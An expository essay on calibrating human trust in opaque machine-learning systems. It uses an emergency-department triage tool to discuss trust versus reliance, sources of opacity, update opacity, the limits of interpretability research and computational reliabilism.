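# Calibrating Trust in Learning Systems That Cannot Be Fully Inspected

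## Trust, reliance and the people who depend on a learning system

A learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from patterns extracted from training data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Hospitals, lenders and law firms use such systems, but few of the people who depend on one can examine all of it, so most must decide how far to trust it on partial evidence. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. The idea predates current AI and developed in research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, where operators sometimes trusted machines that were failing and sometimes rejected ones that worked.

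### A triage tool and its stakeholders

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse assigns an acuity level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The nurse does this within minutes and with little information, according to ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023). Between 2021 and 2023, three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system introduced a learning system to help nurses choose the level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

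The software takes in the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. From these it computes three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit the patient. If either of the first two is high enough, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level and a short plain-language explanation based on how much each input contributed to the prediction. The nurse may assign a different level.

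After the departments adopted the tool, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Patients at those levels commonly go to fast-track areas, some of which have no beds, so underrating a seriously ill patient's urgency can send that patient to a place meant for minor complaints.

Several kinds of people have a stake in that not happening, and each has a different view of the system.

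| Stakeholder | What they can see | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, code, test results | What to predict, and when the model is good enough to release |
| Purchaser (the hospital) | The vendor's documents; its own waiting times, outcomes and revenue | Whether to buy the tool, and whether to keep it |
| Triage nurse | The patient, the recommended level, the short explanation | Which level to assign |
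| Patient | The nurse and the wait | Whether to accept the level or question it |
| Regulator | What the manufacturer files or publishes | Whether the tool is a medical device, and what evidence to require |

Their interests also differ. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and licensed it to Radiometer, which sells it. The university and two of the evaluation's authors are due royalties, and Radiometer's parent company, Danaher, paid for the evaluation. Levin and colleagues estimate that the purchasing hospitals' operating margin grew by $12.6 million over 180 days if most of their costs are fixed, and by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. The evaluation measured patient flow and money, but not how often nurses caught a wrong recommendation, which is what a patient would most want to know.

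The patient may not know there is anything to ask about. In 2020 the Partnership on AI, a research organisation with members from companies and civil society, held a workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports one policymaker's remark there that "most people do not know they are interacting with AI". It also concludes that explanation techniques mostly served developers debugging their own models.

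A regulator must first determine which software it has authority over. In the United States, a 2016 statute excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives one of the conditions: the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, the FDA recommends meeting this condition by having the software or its label identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated. The condition concerns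 the maker's intent, and it is doubtful that a nurse with a few minutes per patient could carry out such a review.

### What training produces

Developers of a triage model start with records of past visits whose outcomes they already know. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes a model built from records of over a million visits, which a New York hospital group compared with the judgement of more than 500 nurses. In one common method, the model begins as a formula with many adjustable numbers. The training procedure runs some records through the formula, compares the output with what happened to those patients, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more records many thousands of times.

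Training produces the final set of numbers. If the finished formula gives a fast pulse more weight in patients over seventy, it does so because that pattern reduced error on old records, not because anyone wrote such a rule. People did choose the inputs, the outcomes to predict and the scheme that turns probabilities into levels, and those choices matter. For example, a model trained on past admissions predicts whom the hospital tends to admit, which can differ from who needs a bed.

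A tester can check a conventional program against a written specification of what it should do. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) points out that data-driven systems typically come with little specification, which makes it hard to establish whether they deserve trust. Even a developer who can see every parameter in such a system may be unable to tell what the parameters do together.

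### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). Other researchers had treated trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable or a kind of behaviour. Lee and See defined it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They reasoned that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only when circumstances allow. Reliance, the observable act of following the system's output, comes at the end of that sequence. Because workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, a researcher who defines trust as behaviour will mistake their effects for the effects of trust.

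Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that a person may also distrust a system and still have to rely on it. On a crowded night, a nurse who distrusts the triage tool may accept its levels because checking each one takes too long. A colleague who trusts the tool may choose level 3 before looking at the screen, without relying on it, even though her choice matches its recommendation.

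Trustworthiness is a system's actual ability to do what someone trusts it to do under given conditions, so the same software can be trustworthy for adults with chest pain and untrustworthy for infants. Reliance is *appropriate* when a person follows the system where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong. Overreliance means following a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Lee and See give examples of both from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

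### Lee and See: how trust can fail to match capability

Lee and See illustrate calibration by plotting a person's trust against the system's capability. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. A single point on the diagonal is not enough, so they add two further properties.

*Resolution* is how finely trust follows changes in capability. Suppose the triage software, which uses a separately trained model at each site, makes the right recommendation 95% of the time at one hospital, 80% at another and 60% at a third. A nurse who works at all three and expects 82%, 80% and 77% is close to correct on average, but her trust barely changes despite the large differences in accuracy. At the third hospital, she will follow many bad recommendations.

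*Specificity* is how closely trust is matched to a particular component or moment. With high functional specificity, a nurse trusts the model's predictions of intensive care and emergency surgery to different degrees if one is better than the other. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops when a faulty sensor gives the model bad oxygen readings and recovers after the sensor is repaired. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to legal AI, where a lawyer who knows which tasks a tool does poorly can focus on checking those.

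Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people can base trust in automation: *performance* (what it does and has done), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers built it). People can use each to guess at the others, and trust based on only one tends to be fragile. In a learning system, process is the hardest of the three to find out about. The triage nurse has a sentence or two about how the tool works, and must otherwise rely on the performance she has seen and what the hospital has told her about its purpose.

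### Jacovi and colleagues: trust in a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that trusting an AI model always means trusting it to keep a particular *contract*, an explicit or implicit expectation about how it will behave in a given context. The contract might be accuracy, equal performance across racial groups, or the protection of private data. A nurse may have good reason to trust a triage model to be accurate but no good reason to trust it to perform equally well across racial groups.

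Even trust that a model is correct depends on more than its overall accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time, no better than chance. Suppose it is right for nine in ten applicants from one half of the population and for one in ten from the other half. A loan officer who learns this can use the model well, although its overall accuracy has not changed, because she can now tell which outputs are likely to be right.

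Trust on this account also requires the person to recognize the risk of a bad outcome and accept it. A patient who has never heard of the triage software therefore neither trusts nor distrusts it, even if a lot depends on its output.

Their main addition is a causal test. Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's real ability would, at least in principle, change the trust. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right. But if someone secretly degraded the model and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even while the model works. Similarly, a nurse who assumes that all hospital software is right nine times in ten will have calibrated trust in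 a tool that happens to be right that often, but only by luck, and the next software update may change the tool's accuracy.

Warranted trust can be *intrinsic* or *extrinsic*. Intrinsic trust arises when a person understands the model's real reasoning and finds that it matches good reasoning on the task, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. It requires expertise as well as access to the reasoning, because a layperson may follow every branch of a small decision tree and still not know whether the branches are right. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation, and it is warranted only as far as the test cases resemble future cases.

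Both accounts assume that someone could say what the system should have done. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have no known right answer, stable standard or even settled list of options. In their example, a hiker follows a correct recommendation of the shorter path, gets caught in a storm without shelter, and falls. Well-calibrated trust in the route-finder did not help, because the better question was whether to continue at all. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful where the decision is well defined. Triage is partly well defined. Records show whether a patient went to intensive care, but whether she should have been assigned level 3 or level 4 on a particular evening is a judgement, so trust in the recommended level is harder to score than trust in the predictions behind it.

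### Calibrated people and calibrated models

Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to mean agreement between the probabilities a model outputs and how often the predicted events happen. If the triage model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of admission and the hospital admits 80 of them, the model is calibrated for that group. A nurse who reads 80% as near certainty and expects 98 admissions is still miscalibrated.

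A person can have calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 95% chance of being admitted, and the hospital admits 70. The model is overconfident by 25 percentage points. A nurse who has followed up enough of these patients to expect about 70 admissions has calibrated trust in the model.

A model can be calibrated without being useful. In a department that admits 30% of its patients, a model that outputs 30% for everybody is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help staff choose between two people in the waiting room. Probabilities also often need correction before anyone should see them. Bhatt and colleagues note that a deep-learning model's top probability can be a poor guide to how likely the model is to be right, and that such figures are unreliable for cases unlike the training data.

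### Why raising trust is the wrong goal

Much writing about AI in medicine treats clinicians' hesitation as the problem to solve. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, a review of research on such tools, calls greater transparency essential for "fostering clinician confidence" and smooth adoption. More confidence helps if the tool is good, but this advice does not cover poor ones.

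Suppose one triage model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and nurses expect each to be right 70% of the time. A new explanation screen raises that expectation to 80% for both. The gap between trust and performance shrinks from 20 points to 10 for the better model and grows from 10 to 20 for the worse one. Researchers who measured only trust would count both changes as successes. Miller (2022) makes this criticism of his own field in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, saying that most studies ask participants to rate their trust and treat any rise as good. A good explanation of a poor model should lower trust. Miller adds that people's ratings often don't match what they do.

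People who are generally wary of automation don't necessarily catch more of its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

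*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that people will either blindly accept or completely reject a system that nobody understands, even if it is perfectly safe. Distrust is useful when it comes from the system's real weaknesses. No model is likely to be reliable in every way that matters, and Jacovi and colleagues think warranted distrust is what makes an imperfect model usable. For example, a nurse who knows that the software performs poorly on infants can disregard its recommendations for them and keep using it for other patients.

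## Why parts of a learning system stay unintelligible

A nurse knows to disregard the triage tool's recommendations for infants only if someone has discovered that it does poorly on infants and told her. She might not find out if the vendor keeps its test results private, if she lacks the statistical training to understand them, or if the errors come from thousands of learned numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. In each case the system is *opaque* to her, meaning that she cannot know or understand some part of it that matters to her job.

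*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) traces opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and a mismatch between how learning systems optimise and how people reason. Earlier writing often failed to distinguish these sources, although a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Secrecy, technical training and scale

New York City uses a matching algorithm to assign children to schools. A child's chances at a school depend on priority rules and random lottery numbers, but according to Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), officials do not disclose the process to parents or students. Parents therefore cannot follow the process, even if it is simple. Officials could end this kind of opacity by publishing the process or, where publication would do harm, by showing it to an auditor.

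Publishing a system's code does little for people who cannot read it. A patient who received the triage model's source code and a list of its learned numbers would know no more about her own wait. Burrell's remedy is wider education in how computer systems work, but an expert who examined the system on the patient's behalf would help her sooner. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes such a system as opaque *in practice*, meaning that this user cannot understand it although someone else could. The paper adds that experts also face practical limits, since a person who understands every operation in a network may still be unable to work through all of its connections.

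The mismatch with human reasoning would remain even if everyone could read the code. Training adjusts a very large number of weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences the next) together to reduce a single measure of error, and nothing in that procedure favours intermediate steps that a person would recognise. Burrell's example is a network that reads handwritten digits. A person might explain that a figure is an 8 because it has one closed loop above another. The network does not divide the task into loops, bars and diagonals, so a developer can print out all its weights without finding such an explanation. One remedy is to choose a simpler model, such as a points score or a short decision tree. Another is to analyse the finished network with special tools, which so far give partial answers.

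Wood and Rebera go further and argue that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque *in principle*, meaning that no human could understand core aspects of them. Their main reason is that training sets part of the program without a person overseeing it or knowing which parts came from the data. This is good evidence that nobody understands the system when training ends, but whether somebody could understand it later depends on what tools people can build.

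### What each role needs to know

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a system as opaque to a person at a particular time if that person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the facts someone could cite to explain what it does. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) applies this definition to machine learning and concludes that opacity is always relative to a person, and that the remedy depends on that person's role.

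Zednik works through a system that estimates the risk of lending to a bank customer:

- The teller who enters the data needs to know the format of each field. A date of birth typed in the wrong order produces a meaningless result.
- The back-office employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a relatively high risk.
- The applicant needs to know which factors counted, for instance that a low income led to the refusal.
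- A regulator needs to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk.
- The developer needs to know which internal variables carry the information from input to output, because otherwise she can't efficiently correct the fault that the regulator finds.

Only the developer has to look inside the network. The applicant and the regulator want to know which facts about people the system has picked up on, and Zednik describes this as looking out at the world in which the system learned. A list of weights would not answer their question even if they could read it. Sometimes it would not answer the developer's question either, because many networks represent abstract properties that do not correspond neatly to individual weights.

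Some philosophers have argued that opacity does not stop anyone other than developers from doing their job. Zednik replies that they overlook how many different jobs there are. The loan example supports him, but it also shows that the roles depend on each other. An applicant can learn the true reason for a refusal only if someone at the bank or its supplier has established it, and with a complex model that person may first have to do the kind of work a developer does.

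Humphreys also described *essential* opacity, where it is impossible for a person to know all the relevant elements. Zednik points out that Humphreys meant practical impossibility, which varies with the time, money and computing power a person has. Better tools can therefore reduce how much is impossible to know.

### What the model encodes and how it learned

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes two things a developer may fail to understand. *Prediction opacity* means not knowing which real-world patterns the finished function encodes. *Learning opacity* means not understanding how the weights changed during training or why training behaved as it did.

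Prediction opacity matters because a model can be accurate for a bad reason. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information accidentally left in the image. The network may score well until it processes images without that information. Such errors are hard to foresee when the features a network uses do not match any human concept. In older psychiatric research, specialists helped choose features such as the thickness of the cortex and could say why each one belonged, but no specialist has justified the features that a network constructs itself.

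Humphreys concluded from this that machine learning could push human scientists out of the centre of science. Ratti thinks this conclusion is too pessimistic, because scientists keep meaningful control over other important parts of the process. The same is true outside science. For example, the developers of a triage model can explain the choices they made before training even if they cannot explain the weights.

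Learning opacity affects even people with complete access to a system. Researchers still struggle to explain *grokking* and *benign overfitting*, which standard theory did not lead them to expect. In grokking, a network that memorised its training examples long ago abruptly begins to do well on new ones. In benign overfitting, a network fits the random noise in its training data but still predicts well. Stein and Raidl argue that such puzzles arise from the nature of training, and that some of this opacity may be impossible to remove.

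### Is learning opacity irreducible?

They compare training with complex systems in nature, such as weather and animal populations. They identify three properties that make those systems hard to understand and look for each in neural networks.

*Sensitivity to the starting point* means that a small difference at the beginning can grow into a large one. A standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of population growth in which each generation's size is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the size of the previous generation. After ten generations, a population that starts at 0.51 reaches about 0.53, while one that starts at 0.52 reaches about 0.996.

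Developers draw a neural network's initial weights at random from a probability distribution. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which changing only the parameters of that distribution altered the final error rate by up to 12 percentage points. In another experiment, a network learned with one setting and failed to learn with another. Developers have few principles for predicting such effects and often have to guess.

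*Feedback* means that parts of a system affect the conditions that in turn affect them. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight by this rule:

new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The *loss* measures the model's error, the slope gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, and ε is a small number that controls the size of the step. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of the others. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and should output 1 when its input is 1. With squared error as the loss, the slope for *a* is −2*b*(1 − *ab*). If *a* and ε are both 0.1, the first step moves *a* to about 0.12 when *b* is 0.1, but to 0.42 when *b* is 2. The same step also changes *b*, by an amount that depends on *a*. If both weights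 start at zero, both slopes are zero and the network never learns.

Researchers have not found a usable theory of how individual weights develop in a system with millions of them, though a student can work this out on paper for a system with two. Instead, they run experiments and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl write that these researchers often design tests that favour the result they want, leave key concepts poorly defined, and overstate how reliable their statistics are. Other groups have been unable to reproduce some of the findings.

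A network's *sensitivity to context* is its sensitivity to its training data and to the order in which the data arrive. Some of this is desirable, because a model that ignored its data could not learn. But Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a change to a single training image reversed the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The change was too small for a person to see, so nobody could have foreseen its effect by looking at the image.

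They argue that all three properties are fundamental to how networks learn, and that removing them would produce a different kind of learning. They conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and that the search for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable models from the outset, "might be a pipe dream".

The final step is weaker than the rest. A property can be permanent without making a system permanently unintelligible, and several of Stein and Raidl's own observations suggest that this property doesn't. Sensitivity to the starting point makes weather hard to predict largely because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. Developers don't have that problem because, as Stein and Raidl say, the code, settings and data together completely describe the training process. Apart from small differences in hardware and rounding, a developer can repeat the same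 training with one image left out and see what changes, though this may be expensive for a large model. A meteorologist cannot rerun the weather with one condition changed.

The experiments on initial weights also showed why training can stall. Some starting distributions push many units into a range where their output hardly responds to changes in input, so the weights behind them barely change. The researchers used this finding to propose better starting distributions. Training is still sensitive to the initial weights, but developers now understand more of that sensitivity.

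Even when feedback prevents a detailed description of a system, a coarser one may still work. Stein and Raidl mention a classic model of predators and prey. Individual hunts affect the size of both populations, which affects later hunts, yet biologists can describe the populations mathematically without following each animal. Stein and Raidl suggest looking for a similar level of description in machine learning. They leave open whether sensitivity to training data prevents general explanations, since they know of no study that has tested this.

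Their argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that developers often cannot tell how training will turn out without running it, and may never have a readable account of how each weight reached its value. This does not imply that they can't explain the features of training they care about, much less that they can never understand the finished model.

### When an update changes the answer

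A nurse who has used a triage tool for a year has learned something about when it goes wrong, even if she doesn't know how it works. An update can make that knowledge obsolete. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for cases where even experts who inspect the system cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

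In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After the developer updates the system, a second patient arrives with the same relevant symptoms and history, and the system produces a completely different diagnosis. The doctor can't assume that the newer diagnosis is better, because an update that improves accuracy overall can still make some outputs worse. She may also begin to doubt the first patient's diagnosis.

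The same thing can happen between two copies of a system at the same time. If two hospitals update their copies separately on local data, a doctor who works at both may get different answers for identical patients.

Developers have good reasons to update a model, because the data it receives may stop matching the data it learned from, a problem called *dataset shift*. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, so that the same facts reach the model in a new format. A wealthier population may move into the district and bring different illnesses. A celebrity's diagnosis may send many more people to be checked for a rare condition. If the hospital refused all updates, it would keep a familiar tool, but the tool's accuracy might steadily decline.

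Ordinary explanations do not solve the problem, because they cover only the current version of the model. One of three alternatives Hatherley considers is a *bi-factual explanation*, which would show why the old version gave one answer and the new version another. Few researchers have worked on these, and they would probably only approximate the real change. Another is an *update card*, which would list changes in the model's accuracy, training data and known limits. A nurse could learn from it to be careful, but not why a particular recommendation had changed.

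Developers could also try to keep updates *compatible*. The compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 test cases and the new one on 88. If the new version gets 72 of the original 80 right, the score is 72/80, or 0.9. Accuracy has risen by eight points, but a user who learned to rely on the old version will now go wrong in eight cases. A high score means fewer of these surprises but doesn't explain the ones that remain.

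People also change their advice without explaining why, so Hatherley asks whether it is unfair to hold machines to a higher standard. He answers that a colleague can respond to questions about a change of mind, whereas a model's users usually cannot find out whether the reason for a change was strong or weak. He accepts that unexplained changes in human guidance do harm too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent changes to the advice on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful.

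Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, so a new version can replace the old one before anyone has finished a full review.

### How much interpretability tools can explain

*Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. Researchers look for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, and *circuits*, connected parts that together carry out a recognisable procedure. Much of this research studies large language models, which generate text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models are far larger than a typical triage model, and their developers often cannot say how they produce their answers. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the work to gardening in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025). A gardener can grow a tomato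 plant by watering and weeding without knowing how the plant works.

Interpretability researchers have had some success explaining how models work. For example, given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters, continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) identifies a circuit that accounts for most of this behaviour. It uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from such results that networks contain structure that people can sometimes reverse-engineer. It also finds a substantial gap between explaining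 one behaviour in GPT-2 Small and explaining reasoning, planning or deception in the largest current models.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied a newer method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network and used it to draw a graph of how features influenced one another on a single prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas becoming active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which was strong evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step in the original answer.

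The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the explanations themselves, and even a successful graph showed only part of the computation, so the result does not mean that experts understand a quarter of what the model does. According to Anthropic's own summary of the work, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

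According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one specific token. At three hours per token, an expert would need 1,200 hours to study a 400-token answer that way, and would still have to work out how the steps fit together. It is also hard to tell whether a circuit is the whole explanation or one of several mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. If researchers disable one component, others sometimes take over its work, which makes the component look less important than it was. An intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

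Systems that act over many steps are even harder to explain. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent that operates websites may make a small early mistake that leads to larger ones later, and the relevant computation is spread across many steps. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that existing methods give partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the abilities people most want to understand.

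For now, experts can sometimes explain why a large model produced a particular word and test that explanation by experiment, but they cannot give a regulator a full account of how the model will behave. Researchers have separately run experiments on whether simpler explanations help the people who use these systems.

### The case against accepting opacity

Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate the importance of technical opacity, for three reasons. The organisation that builds or buys a system chooses the type of model, and therefore how opaque the system will be. Explainable models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones. Even when nobody can follow a model's calculations, its owner can disclose what it was built to predict and what data it learned from.

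A person can learn a great deal about a system without understanding its internal workings, so this is consistent with the findings on interpretability. Amazon once built a model to screen CVs and found through testing that it disadvantaged women. The company could discover this without interpreting every weight, but it needed to see the model's outputs for many CVs, whereas an individual applicant sees only one decision. The claim about performance needs more care, because the size of the loss varies by task and nobody has found a simple model that does what a large language model does.

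Cofone and Strandburg are mainly concerned with deliberate secrecy. They treat the organisation that makes decisions as an *agent* acting for a *principal*, the public, whose interests it may not share. Secrecy can protect a useful system, but it can also hide bias, careless design or cost-cutting, and outsiders can't easily tell which, so they would not take an organisation's reasons for secrecy at face value.

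One common reason for keeping a system's rules secret is to prevent *gaming*, since people who know the rules may make themselves look more eligible than they are. Uber drivers, for example, have used online forums to coordinate and exploit the company's system for managing them, and Uber has changed the system in response. But Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions. The system must rely on imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure. The disclosure must concern something people can change. Changing it must be worthwhile for them. And the change must improve a person's result without making them more deserving of it.

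The triage tool's inputs include how the patient arrived. If patients learned that arriving by ambulance led to a more urgent level, some might call one unnecessarily, which would meet all four of these conditions. But patients cannot change their age, would find it hard to fake most vital signs, and have no control over the choice of training data or the outcomes that the model predicts. A fear of gaming might therefore justify withholding the weight given to ambulance arrivals, but not these other details.

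Trade secrecy is the other common reason. Companies argue that if they had to reveal their work, competitors would copy it and they would have less reason to invest. Cofone and Strandburg reply that this argument fails when a public body develops a system itself, because the public has already paid for it. It is also weak when a government commissions a custom system, since the contract can cover the cost of development. They take it more seriously for products that a company develops once and sells to many customers, such as the triage software.

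Cofone and Strandburg doubt that secrecy should be unlimited. Trade secret law normally allows competitors to work out how a product works by studying it. A competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, but it can't do the same with a decision system whose results are scattered among thousands of patients or borrowers. The owner may also hold the only data from which anyone could build a rival. A market rewards good products only if buyers can judge their quality, and buyers of decision systems often can't, even after using them, so secrecy may reward poor systems as well as good ones. Cofone and Strandburg instead propose staged disclosure, starting with a system's patterns of error.

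Their case rests mostly on legal and economic reasoning, so it doesn't establish how often organisations use secrecy to hide poor work. It is still a reason to ask what kind of opacity is involved before accepting it. Secrecy has the most direct remedy because somebody already has the information, while remedies are slower and less complete when nobody has it yet.

| Source of opacity | Who is affected | What could remove or reduce it |
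|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Patients, applicants, purchasers and outside researchers | Publication, or access for an auditor where publication would cause gaming or copying |
| Lack of technical training | Patients, most users, and some purchasers and regulators | Education, plain descriptions suited to the person's role, or an expert acting for them |
| Prediction opacity (what the trained model encodes) | Everyone, including developers | A simpler model from the start; interpretability tools, which so far explain only parts of large models |
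| Learning opacity (how training produced the model) | Mainly developers and researchers | Repeated training with one thing changed, and theories that describe training in coarser terms; a readable history of every weight may never exist |
| Update opacity (why a new version gives different outputs) | Regular users, and reviewers who examined an earlier version | Explanations that compare versions, notes on what changed, and updates that preserve correct outputs |

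## Philosophical arguments for trusting a system without inspecting it

Interpretability tools cannot yet give a doctor or a regulator a full account of a large model. Some people conclude that nobody should believe such a model's outputs until somebody can explain them. Others reply that people already believe many things, with good reason, without knowing the mechanisms behind them. They argue that how people built and tested a system, and its record since, can justify believing its outputs.

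### The transparency argument

The case against believing an opaque system has three premises:

1. A person is justified in believing an output only if she has good reasons to think it is correct.
2. Those reasons must come from the system's workings, meaning the steps that led to the output.
3. She cannot know the workings of an opaque system.

If the argument is sound, a nurse who believes the output of an opaque triage tool is not justified in believing it, even if the output is true. She is in the same position as a nurse who correctly guesses a patient's blood type.

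Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, examine this reasoning as it applies to computer simulations, such as programs that calculate how an epidemic will spread. They treat the steps of a computation as the steps of an argument for its result. A person may be unable to check these steps because she has no access to them or because there are too many. Most scientific simulations have too many steps for anyone to check, so this reasoning implies that scientists are not justified in believing the results of most of their simulations. Durán and Formanek think scientists often are justified, which means one of the premises must be false.

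Defenders of transparency usually accept the first two premises and try to make the third false. For example, they might use a second program to highlight the parts of a skin photograph that most influenced a diagnosis of melanoma. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that the doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program, which may leave out variables that mattered. If she must see its workings too, she will need a third program, and so on without end. This is a good objection to programs that approximate a model from outside, but it doesn't apply to a short points score, because the steps the doctor reads are the whole calculation.

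### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek reject the second premise. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

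In the same way, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for reliability. The first is verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with real-world measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Agreement makes it less likely that a result comes from one model's simplifications. The third is how well similar methods worked on earlier problems. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

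Goldman's theory does not require a person to show that the process behind her belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek partly restore that requirement by asking researchers who rely on a validation method to have reasons for thinking it works. Those reasons may depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. Their view therefore faces a regress similar to the one Durán and Jongsma find in explanation programs. The regress may be less of a problem for validation in practice, because validation soon reaches something people can observe, such as whether a patient died.

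Durán and Jongsma apply the view to medicine. They imagine an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the system is reliable. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning in general and groups the evidence, which he calls *reliability indicators*, into three types:

- *Technical performance* covers accuracy, error rates, the handling of data, and behaviour on unfamiliar cases. For a triage tool, this includes how often its predictions of intensive care come true.
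- *Computer-based scientific practice* covers how well the system incorporates established concepts, theories and expert knowledge. For example, emergency doctors might confirm that the tool's outcomes are sensible measures of urgency.
- *Social construction of reliability* covers the debate, replication and criticism through which communities accept or reject a system. Independent researchers might repeat the developer's tests at other hospitals.

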